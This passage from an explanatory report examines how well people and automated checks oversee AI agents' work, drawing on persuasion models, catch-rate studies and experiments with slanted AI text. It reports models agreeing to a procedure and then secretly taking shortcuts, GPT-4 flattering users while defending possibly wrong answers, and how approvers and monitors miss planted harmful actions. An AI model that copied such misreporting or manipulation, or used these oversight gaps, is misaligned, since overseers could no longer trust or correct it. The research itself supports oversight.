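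Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 30 per cent is below her threshold. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30 per cent of defendants. The prosecutor does best with something in between. Suppose the investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and points to guilt with probability x when the defendant is innocent. If the result points to guilt, Bayes's rule gives the judge's new estimate:

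probability of guilt = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

She convicts if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.7x to be no more than 0.3. The largest x that meets this condition is 3/7. The share of defendants she then convicts is

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6

Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones. The judge convicts these 60, half of whom are innocent, and correctly acquits the other 40. Nobody has told her anything false, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

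She convicts anyway because a result that points to guilt raises the probability of guilt to exactly 50 per cent. At that point she has no reason to prefer either verdict, and the model assumes that she then convicts. She is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without any investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence.

Her rationality limits how many convictions the prosecutor can get. Her estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30 per cent across all defendants, because that is the share who are guilty. He can leave her certain of innocence in some cases and exactly at her threshold in others, but he can't raise the average. If she starts below her threshold, the highest possible conviction rate is therefore the share of guilty defendants divided by the threshold. With a threshold of 50 per cent, that is 0.3/0.5 = 60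 per cent. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it is 0.3/0.9, or about 33 per cent, and only about 3 of every 33 people convicted would be innocent.

A little independent information helps the judge, since the prosecutor's evidence leaves her exactly undecided. Suppose that after a result pointing to guilt she runs her own check, which clears one innocent defendant in five and never clears a guilty one. She would free 6 of the 30 innocent people she would otherwise have convicted, and be right in 76 cases out of 100. But if the prosecutor knows about the check in advance and designs the investigation around it, the conviction rate can return to 60 per cent, eliminating her gain. A check that works well against honest errors may therefore be much less useful against a proposer that anticipates it.

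Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention a much stronger defence. If the judge can commit in advance to acquit unless the evidence leaves no doubt, the prosecutor does best by investigating fully, and the judge convicts exactly the 30 guilty defendants. The rule is hard to keep because she must sometimes acquit a defendant she thinks is probably guilty.

The judge needs evidence before she will convict, but someone who reviews an agent's drafts usually expects them to be fine. If 1 per cent of drafts are harmful, a rational approver would accept them unread unless approving a harmful draft were more than 99 times as bad for her as rejecting a harmless one. A proposer whose approver accepts drafts unread doesn't need to design an investigation to persuade her.

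The proposer in this model must also know a lot about the approver. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40 per cent of defendants. If earlier prosecutors had all designed their investigations as above, half of those convicted would have been guilty, so the true share of guilty defendants would be 20 per cent. An investigation designed for a 30 per cent share would then raise the judge's estimate of the probability of guilt to only 37 per cent, and she would acquit everyone.

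### What carries over to AI agents

In all three models, the proposer has a stable aim that differs from the approver's. If their interests match, the models predict no harm, and approval adds little. Aghion and Tirole's principal gets her full profit when she rubber-stamps, Romer and Rosenthal's official proposes 50, and the prosecutor investigates fully.

Many current AI agents may be close to that case. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that most of them have no hidden agenda, though it expects this to change as agents begin to act for different people and organisations. But an agent can have a stable leaning without having an agenda. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) gave models business dilemmas with two defensible options and tested whether a legitimate change in circumstances would change the recommendation. An openly available model changed its recommendation much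 less readily after its developer trained it to follow values such as honesty and avoiding harm, and leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. In a separate task, the training also shifted which groups, such as customers or shareholders, the model put first. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this shift lowers α for any company with different priorities. Park likewise concludes from their theory that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

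The models leave out ordinary mistakes by the proposer. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate either knows everything or admits that he knows nothing. An agent that accidentally misses a contract clause fits neither case, and it can do damage even if its interests match the approver's perfectly.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this case. A worker chooses how often to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to check the result, and redoes the task if she finds an error. In their illustration, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time on her own and the AI system 65 per cent. If she hands over the task and catches half of the system's errors, the success rate is

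0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.78

That is better than either alone. If she checks nothing, it falls to 65 per cent, which is worse for her employer than having no AI. She may still prefer not to check, because she saves the effort and bears only part of the loss from failure. Huang and colleagues show that a tiny difference in checking skill can make a worker switch from checking carefully to not checking. The workers in their model have no automation bias, so training people to be less trusting would not remove the problem. The person who approves an AI agent's actions is often an employee in this position.

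Aghion and Tirole's main argument for leaving subordinates alone probably does not apply to AI agents. They argue that a person who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, and conclude that a well-run firm keeps its managers somewhat overloaded. An AI agent is unlikely to search less thoroughly because somebody rejected its draft earlier in the day. With AI, the organisation needs to protect the approver's effort instead. Athey, Bryan and Gans find in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an organisation that wants a person to keep investigating is more likely to give that person the decision, and may even choose to invest less in making the AI reliable.

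Kamenica and Gentzkow's result carries over least well to AI agents, because it assumes that the proposer commits publicly to a way of investigating. This is realistic for prosecutors, who must disclose important evidence that favours the accused under US law, and for drug companies, which must register a trial before they run it. An AI agent usually just describes what it did. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models, most of them now old, to open files one at a time. Under default conditions, none of them followed the procedure. One model agreed to it in all ten sessions and then took a shortcut each time. Nine people who read only the models' text could not reliably tell in which sessions the models had complied, but the automatic log of the models' actions showed this directly. A log can therefore supply some of the commitment that an agent's own account lacks.

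A proposer without commitment has less power over a rational approver. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their prosecutor gains at least as much as he could by any other way of communicating with the judge. If he could say anything and she could not check it, she would ignore him and acquit everyone. People may not be so disciplined, and the 60 per cent ceiling on convictions does not hold if the judge believes whatever he says.

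Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it doesn't itself change anyone's payoff and the listener can't check it. In the standard model, an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and wants the listener to choose a slightly higher one. The gap between the two is the adviser's bias. If both behave strategically, the adviser can credibly convey only a rough range. With a bias of 0.12, for example, the adviser can credibly convey only whether the number is above or below 0.26. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI models the adviser's role and payoffs. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias rather than a vague range, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth.

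This is more reassuring about how those models behaved than about what they can do. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many ranges the theory predicts, the reasoning models gave a correct range in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages. Also, a listener can subtract a bias only if they know its size, and a two-page report has no single number to subtract it from.

### When approval is a real constraint

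In these models, the right to reject a proposal guarantees the approver rather little. Romer and Rosenthal's approver ends up as well off as if she had rejected the proposal, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge as well off as if she had heard no evidence. This guarantee is still worth having when the fallback is safe, because a rational approver who understands her situation does not, on average, end up worse off than with no proposal at all, though she needs more than a veto to do better.

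Most importantly, the approver needs information that does not come from the proposer. Such information raises E in Aghion and Tirole's model and resolves the judge's indecision. Several recent works on AI reach the same view without the mathematics. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human review is meaningful only if the person "can independently see into the loop", whereas current agents control how their work is shown. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) would call approval substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation.

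The approver also needs enough time for each decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists lack of time among the things that make approval "largely formal", and suggests limiting what an agent can do without extra authorisation so that reviewers can concentrate on the decisions that matter most. Romer and Rosenthal's budget example gives a separate reason not to require approval for everything. If rejection would stop work that the approver cannot do without, her threat to reject is weak. Letting routine work continue by default strengthens that threat.

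An approver who has an acceptable fallback, can edit the proposal easily, or has another proposal from an independent source gives the proposer less power. A standing rule that she approves nothing without evidence she can verify also helps, provided she enforces it even on drafts that look fine. The rule works better for prices than for omissions, but requiring the agent to state that no other clause matters at least gives a second reader a claim to test.

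These conditions do not substitute for one another. The purchasing manager who approved the carton comparison had a good fallback in staying with Birch, and she could edit whatever she liked. She was missing only the clause about the minimum purchase, but without it she had no reason to do either.

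## Experiments on how often reviewers catch planted problems

The approvers in the economic models read carefully and go wrong only because they lack information or alternatives. Experimenters can measure how carefully real reviewers read by planting a problem and recording who stops it. In the largest recent test, anyone who read the prompt should have noticed the problem.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of whether people notice a dangerous command before approving it. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in manual mode it asks the user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session,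 one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check, which blocks commands it classifies as risky, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. With so many testers, the sampling error in the human figure is only about two percentage points either way.

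The testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Habit or tiredness could explain this, but part of the fall may reflect who was still in the sample by then, since people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers' own work wasn't at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer working on a live system, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it announced in the same article that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default for most individual and team subscribers. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this study, which matters because a check could catch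 every harmful command by blocking all commands.

The planted command was also conspicuous, so the study mainly measures whether people read what they approve. It can't show how often they would notice a slanted sentence or a missing contract clause, though someone who doesn't read at all will miss those too. But a manager who needs a two-page comparison to make a decision may well read it more closely than a tester reads yet another prompt, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. Even careful reading of a command may not be enough. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Shall We Approve?* that approval systems that judged only a command's text prevented little harm, while one that also checked the command's effects in a trial run prevented much more.

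### What a second reviewer adds

An organisation could use both a person and an automated check. Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the check allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check let it through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
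| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Human reviewers and the check together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. Adding the check to human review raises the catch rate by 76 percentage points, while an organisation that already has the check gains about half a point by adding a person.

The testers caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5.2 per cent (6 of 116) of those it missed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Presumably some commands were less obviously dangerous, which made them harder for both the testers and the check to catch.

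The catch rate of two gates in a row is

combined catch rate = c₁ + (1 − c₁) × c₂

Here c₁ is the first gate's catch rate, and c₂ is the second gate's catch rate on the items that the first gate missed, not on all items. For the check and the testers, the formula gives 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052 = 0.896. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of harmful items. If their misses are unrelated, the second catches 60 per cent of the 40 per cent that the first missed, and the pair catches 84 per cent. If they miss exactly the same items, the second adds nothing and the pair catches 60 per cent.

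AI reviewers can miss the same problems even when different companies make them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small experiment that planted one bug in each of five short programs. When the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as an off-by-one error in page numbering, Claude found all five on every run. Other bugs were wrong only by the conventions of a trade, such as dividing an insurance premium by a fixed 365 days where the convention is to count the actual days. Four models from three families caught between 0 and 100 per cent of these bugs, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was. A second model does not help catch such a bug if neither model knows the convention.

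The finance director read the carton comparison second and had no contract to check it against, so he could not easily catch what the purchasing manager had missed.

### How many harmful items get through

The number of harmful items that pass a gate depends on the base rate as well as the catch rate:

expected misses = number of items × base rate × (1 − catch rate)

For 10,000 items, the catch rates from Anthropic's study would give these results:

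| Base rate | Harmful items | Missed by testers alone | Missed by the check alone | Missed by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 864 | 110 | 104 |
| 1% | 100 | 86 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The table illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a prediction of how these gates would perform on reports or emails. If an agent makes a tenth as many errors and the gates catch the same share of them, a tenth as many get through. Adding an independent gate that catches 90 per cent of errors would have the same effect.

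A low base rate also makes false alarms more of a problem. Suppose a gate catches 89 per cent of harmful items and wrongly stops 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 items are harmful, the gate stops 89 harmful items and 495 harmless ones. Anyone who rechecks the stopped items will find that about five in six are harmless, and may start to approve them without checking carefully.

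The table assumes that reviewers work equally hard whatever the base rate, but a sensible reviewer would check a reliable agent less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much less. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find a defect when there is one, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes of somebody's time to deal with a defect that gets out. If the chance of having found a defect rises with checking time as 1 − e^(−V/5), where V is the number of minutes, then the reviewer minimises the total expected time by checking for

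V = 5 ln(q / 0.0085)

minutes. Here q is the share of drafts with a defect, and 0.0085 is 5 divided by 600 − 10. If 10 per cent of drafts are defective, she should check each one for about 12 minutes, and she will catch 92 per cent of the defects. If 2 per cent are defective, she should check for about 4 minutes, and she will catch 58 per cent.

In both cases, 0.85 per cent of drafts go out with a defect. The better agent saves the reviewer eight minutes a draft, but recipients get no fewer errors. Recipients benefit only once the agent's error rate falls below 0.85 per cent, at which point the reviewer should stop checking altogether. Lijo calculates that somebody would have to audit 352 drafts and find no defects to establish that the rate is that low.

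### When harmful items are rare

People catch a smaller share of what they are looking for when it is rarer, even in experiments where nobody is trying to save time. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a visual search task, people look at a series of pictures and report whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray image of a bag. When Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of pictures with a target from 50 to 1 per cent in a 2005 study, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

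At a base rate of 50 per cent, 10,000 pictures contain 5,000 targets, and searchers miss 350 of them (7 per cent). At a base rate of 1 per cent, the pictures contain 100 targets, and searchers miss 30 (30 per cent). Searchers miss fewer targets in total at the lower base rate, but they would have missed only 7 if their miss rate had stayed at 7 per cent.

When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, so they catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that they also answer "absent" faster and look at fewer of the objects in each picture. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of pictures, and attributed the misses mainly to mind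 wandering. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that even trained radiologists and airport security officers miss more targets when they are rare.

It is less clear how far the effect applies to reading. A baggage screener knows roughly what a gun looks like and decides in seconds, while an approver may spend ten minutes on a report without knowing what a problem in it would look like. The approver also usually reads for content as well as for errors. But people can still approve text hurriedly or let their attention wander as they read. In a simulated clerical job, people who handled 300 emails were more likely to fall for an attack when attacks made up 1 per cent of messages than when attacks were more common. This is some evidence that the effect applies to text, although an email attack may be easier to define than a misleading sentence.

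Anthropic's testers also got worse after long runs of harmless prompts, but it's unclear whether this was because harmful prompts were rare or because the testers were tired. To test the effect of rarity directly, researchers could give people comparable AI-written reports and vary only how many contain an error.

### Reading a draft and checking its sources

Lijo also measured how much checking a draft's sources helps AI reviewers. Each draft was a short brief that gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies, nine figures in all. In the faulty drafts, Lijo replaced one figure with a plausible wrong one, such as an earlier quarter's result or another company's. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of the companies' financial statements at a time, and nine lookups covered the whole brief. The companies filed these statements after the model's training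 data was collected, so it could not have learned the figures in training.

The experiment took 540 sessions. In one part of it, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 faulty drafts at each level:

| Lookups | Faulty drafts corrected | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 25 | 0% |
| 1 | 8 of 25 | 32% |
| 3 | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 9 | 25 of 25 | 100% |

The zero in the first row is partly due to how Lijo scored the reviews. An error counted as caught only if the reviewer replaced it with the true figure, which it could hardly do without a source. A reviewer that suspected an error and sent the draft back would have received no credit.

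Reading the brief did help the reviewer decide where to look. With a single lookup, it exposed the error 32 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a random lookup. It was best at catching wrong figures that belonged to another company, because the same number then appeared twice in the brief. Across all reviews with at least one lookup, it caught 89 per cent of these errors, compared with 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds.

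In other sessions the reviewer could choose how much to check. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that reached the client as 600 minutes lost. Checking all nine lines therefore took 27 minutes, and was worth it if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts were faulty. When Lijo truthfully told the reviewer that 2 per cent were faulty, it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews. When the true figure was 10 per cent or more, it always checked every line.

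Lijo then told the reviewer that 3 per cent of the drafts were faulty, when 12 of the 40 were. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of its 40 reviews and let nine of the 12 errors through. When it knew the true rate, it let none through. By the time values in its instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft and lost 135 minutes to errors.

The reviewer corrected an error every time it opened a line that exposed one, and it missed the rest only because it never opened the relevant lines. The result comes from one model following costs written into its prompt, so it is weak evidence about how people behave. But it shows that a reviewer able to recognise errors can still miss most of them because of what it believes about the drafter.

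*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for AI overseers that were given the contrary evidence. They caught nearly all the planted errors, and when they rejected faulty work they named the right fault 98 per cent of the time. Giving them a longer account of how the work had been done didn't make them miss more errors, though it led some models to reject more correct work. Results differ when reviewers have to find the evidence themselves.

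Checking sources can also mislead a reviewer if the drafter chose them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own answer. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with the system's help.

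In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the citations supported the wrong answer, she kept her own in 23 of 25 cases. When she thought that at least one did, she kept her own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign the citations at random, so physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Still, these reviewers did look at a source, and they often gave up a correct answer anyway. A physician who had searched the literature herself might have found the passage that contradicted the AI's answer.

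### Wrong statements in advice and code

Experimenters usually plant statements or code that a reviewer could show to be wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

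The physicians given advice without errors scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 per cent for those whose advice had errors planted in three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with planted errors would be about 23 points. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, so the trial can't show whether the course helped, but it didn't fully protect them from the planted errors.

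An older experiment on radiologists, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced readers. Experience helped a good deal, but wrong suggestions still led even the very experienced readers to make many errors they would otherwise have avoided.

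The damage also depends on how often the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without an accurate AI system. They did harm by adopting its errors in only 12 observations, or 0.2 per cent of all observations. The catch rates in the other studies are shares of the errors, so they can't be compared with this figure. If a system is rarely wrong, the the figure will be low even if people accept most of its mistakes.

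Programmers also find it easier to confirm good output than to reject bad output. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 programmers short functions with assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it would not have helped in deciding which judgments to recheck.

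AI reviewers also often miss errors in plausible code, even when they can run it. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three recent Claude models review 90 changes that AI agents had written for a widely used web framework. All 90 passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. The models caught 55 per cent of the wrong changes in the best setting and 22 per cent in the worst. Across all settings, they rejected about 9 per cent of the correct changes.

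These figures may understate how well the models reviewed. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks. A reviewer that accepts such a change has arguably judged it correctly, given what the user asked for.

In most of these studies, at least a third of the items were faulty. An approver whose agent is wrong once in a hundred times has much less reason to expect a problem. If the low-prevalence effect applies to reading, she would catch a smaller share of the problems than these reviewers did.

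### Omissions

There is less evidence on omissions. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted notes in dentistry and wider healthcare, suggests that clinicians may find them particularly hard to spot. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, but that figure covers errors in general and doesn't show how many omissions the reviewers caught. A clinician who reviews a note about her own patient also remembers the consultation, while the purchasing manager had no memory of Alder's contract to compare with her agent's summary.

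Kaufman and colleagues asked their programmers about omissions separately. An assertion can be true but leave most of a function's behaviour untested. In one of their examples, a function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a set limit. An AI-written assertion for it tests only the "yes" answers, so a function that always answered "no" would pass. The programmers rated how completely each assertion covered its function, and the correlation between these ratings and the number of deliberately introduced bugs the assertion could detect was only 0.18. The programmers could tell stronger assertions from weaker ones to some extent, but their ratings would be a poor way to find the gaps.

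In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects, including omissions, and followed reviewers closely enough to find out where the reviewers went wrong. Each of 36 people used a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds.

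Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required tests, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to check its work. But in 23 cases the extra checks weren't aimed at any particular requirement. For instance, rerunning the example from the instructions would not necessarily reveal the missing refunds, whereas entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

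In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. In five of those, they looked at the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Of the 43 defects that remained, participants had handed over 34 with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught it, though some of the extra time may have gone on fixing it.

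The refund defect was one of the easier ones, with a catch rate of 75 per cent, compared with only 8 per cent for another task. So an omission isn't always hard to find. But these participants could check the code item by item against a written list of everything it should do. The manager had no such list for the carton comparison, and her two contracts ran to many pages.

### What raised the catch rate

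Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues saw the results of their first three solutions before starting the other three. They caught 27.8 per cent of silent defects before this feedback and 51.4 per cent after it. They became better at recognising a defect when the evidence showed one, but were no more likely to run extra checks. Practice could account for some of the improvement, since the study had no group that continued without feedback. Participants' confidence in their work barely changed.

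A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the agent's code had plainly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

Researchers have had trouble overcoming the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only change that raised the catch rate for rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms. Pairing searchers did not help, which is another reason to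 expect little from a second approver who does the same job in the same way. Later studies report improvements from motivating searchers, giving them false feedback, and inserting probe trials.

A company could use the bursts in approval work by occasionally giving its reviewers a batch of drafts with known faults and then showing them what they missed. This would also measure what share of faults they catch, which the company can rarely learn from ordinary work. The company wouldn't have to release the faulty drafts, but its reviewers would probably reject more good drafts for a while.

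A warning did little to help reviewers in Lijo's experiment. Some were given the false 3 per cent error rate and told to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified but then checked nothing, and seven of the twelve errors still got through. Kaufman and colleagues attached plain-English comments to some of their assertions, but this brought no overall improvement either. Poor comments made programmers less accurate than good comments did, and more confident than they were without a comment.

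In the study by Shen and colleagues, raising the AI reviewers' effort setting from low to high increased the catch rate from 33 to 55 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 22 to 49 per cent for the smaller Haiku 5.5. An Opus review cost less than ten cents on average, so the extra effort is cheap compared with a programmer's time. However, the gain is no longer statistically clear when the 32 disputed changes are left out.

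Better information can help without extra effort from the reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's automated check with deliberately harmful actions, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about its environment. This included whether code was being sent to a public or private destination, since sending code to a private store may be routine while sending the same code to a public one leaks it. The share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those it had caught.

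## Experiments on how AI text changes the people who approve and read it

A catch rate measures whether reviewers notice a problem, but reading a draft can also change what they think about its subject. A manager who has come to prefer Alder has less reason to look for a flaw in the case for it. After she approves the text, it can change the recipient's mind too. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly with persuasive or slanted text about politics and society.

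### Writing with slanted suggestions

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote short essays on debatable questions. Some used an AI assistant that suggested how to continue what they were typing, and the researchers had set it to favour one side.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw pro-testing suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could press a key to insert them. A third read a fixed list of the AI system's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to make the purpose harder to guess.

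On a five-point scale, people who had seen the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who had written unaided. The fixed list had a weaker effect.

About 30 per cent of participants inserted none of the suggested words, but their attitudes also shifted. So a manager who throws away an agent's draft and writes her own may still repeat the draft's argument.

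In the second experiment, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those who used the slanted assistant shifted towards its position, while the control group's did not. Warning some people about the slant before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others immediately afterwards. Roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

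The warnings failed, which is a problem for any approval step that relies on telling approvers to be sceptical. Unlike the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, who allows for the prosecutor's aim, the people who were warned apparently did not allow for the slant.

It isn't clear why the suggestions worked. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. A manager who approves a finished document has written nothing, so of these, only easier recall would affect her. She is more like the people who read the fixed list, which suggests a smaller effect on her. If she rewrites the draft with the agent sentence by sentence, the larger effect seems more relevant.

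The method comes from an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them received slanted suggestions from GPT-3, a much older model. When the suggestions favoured social media, 45 per cent of writers later said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote unaided. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary), which researchers usually call small.

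The posts shifted by about half a standard deviation, more than the opinions people later reported. Some people had probably accepted sentences for convenience. This matters for a gated agent because the recipient sees only the text, and an approver can keep most of her own opinion while sending out something noticeably more slanted.

Taking longer seemed to weaken the suggestions' influence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the suggestions shifted the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. But people chose their own pace, and the slower writers may have been more careful in other ways. The suggestions also still influenced people who took about five minutes, which was plenty of time to write five sentences.

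People were less likely to notice the slant when they agreed with it. Of those whose opinion matched the assistant's, 10 per cent found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose opinion differed. The purchasing manager was already thinking of switching to Alder, so she was less likely to notice a slant in Alder's favour.

### Asking the agent to justify itself

An approver who doubts a draft can raise those doubts with the agent. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study by Randazzo and colleagues of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who raised doubts with GPT-4 about its answers. The consultants analysed a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommended one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the rhetoric in GPT-4's replies.

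When the consultants questioned its recommendation, the model defended it more intensely the harder they pushed. It first added statistics and analysis. When they challenged it further, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. Randazzo and colleagues call this "persuasion bombing".

The study shows what the model wrote when challenged, but not whether its replies persuaded the consultants. Walsh reports no count of consultants who accepted a wrong recommendation because of the replies. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* likewise says only that the material "could" lead users to override their own judgement. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, so 72 may be the number who challenged the model.

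An adviser who is right will also answer doubts with more evidence. Separating persuasion from justified confidence would require comparing the replies when the first answer was right with those when it was wrong. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, doubts that the task had a correct answer. He also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its replies are a poor guide to how current models respond to criticism.

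Still, any reply from the agent is more text from the same source. If the manager had asked whether Alder was really cheaper, the agent could have repeated the two prices, multiplied them by 25,000 again and mentioned the faster delivery. All of that would have been true, but it would have made her surer of the wrong answer. Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the conversation and having a separate AI system criticise the output.

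*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on how an AI system's written reasons affect people's decisions. In it, 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations, making 3,002 decisions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI were 19 per cent more likely than those who worked alone to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection.

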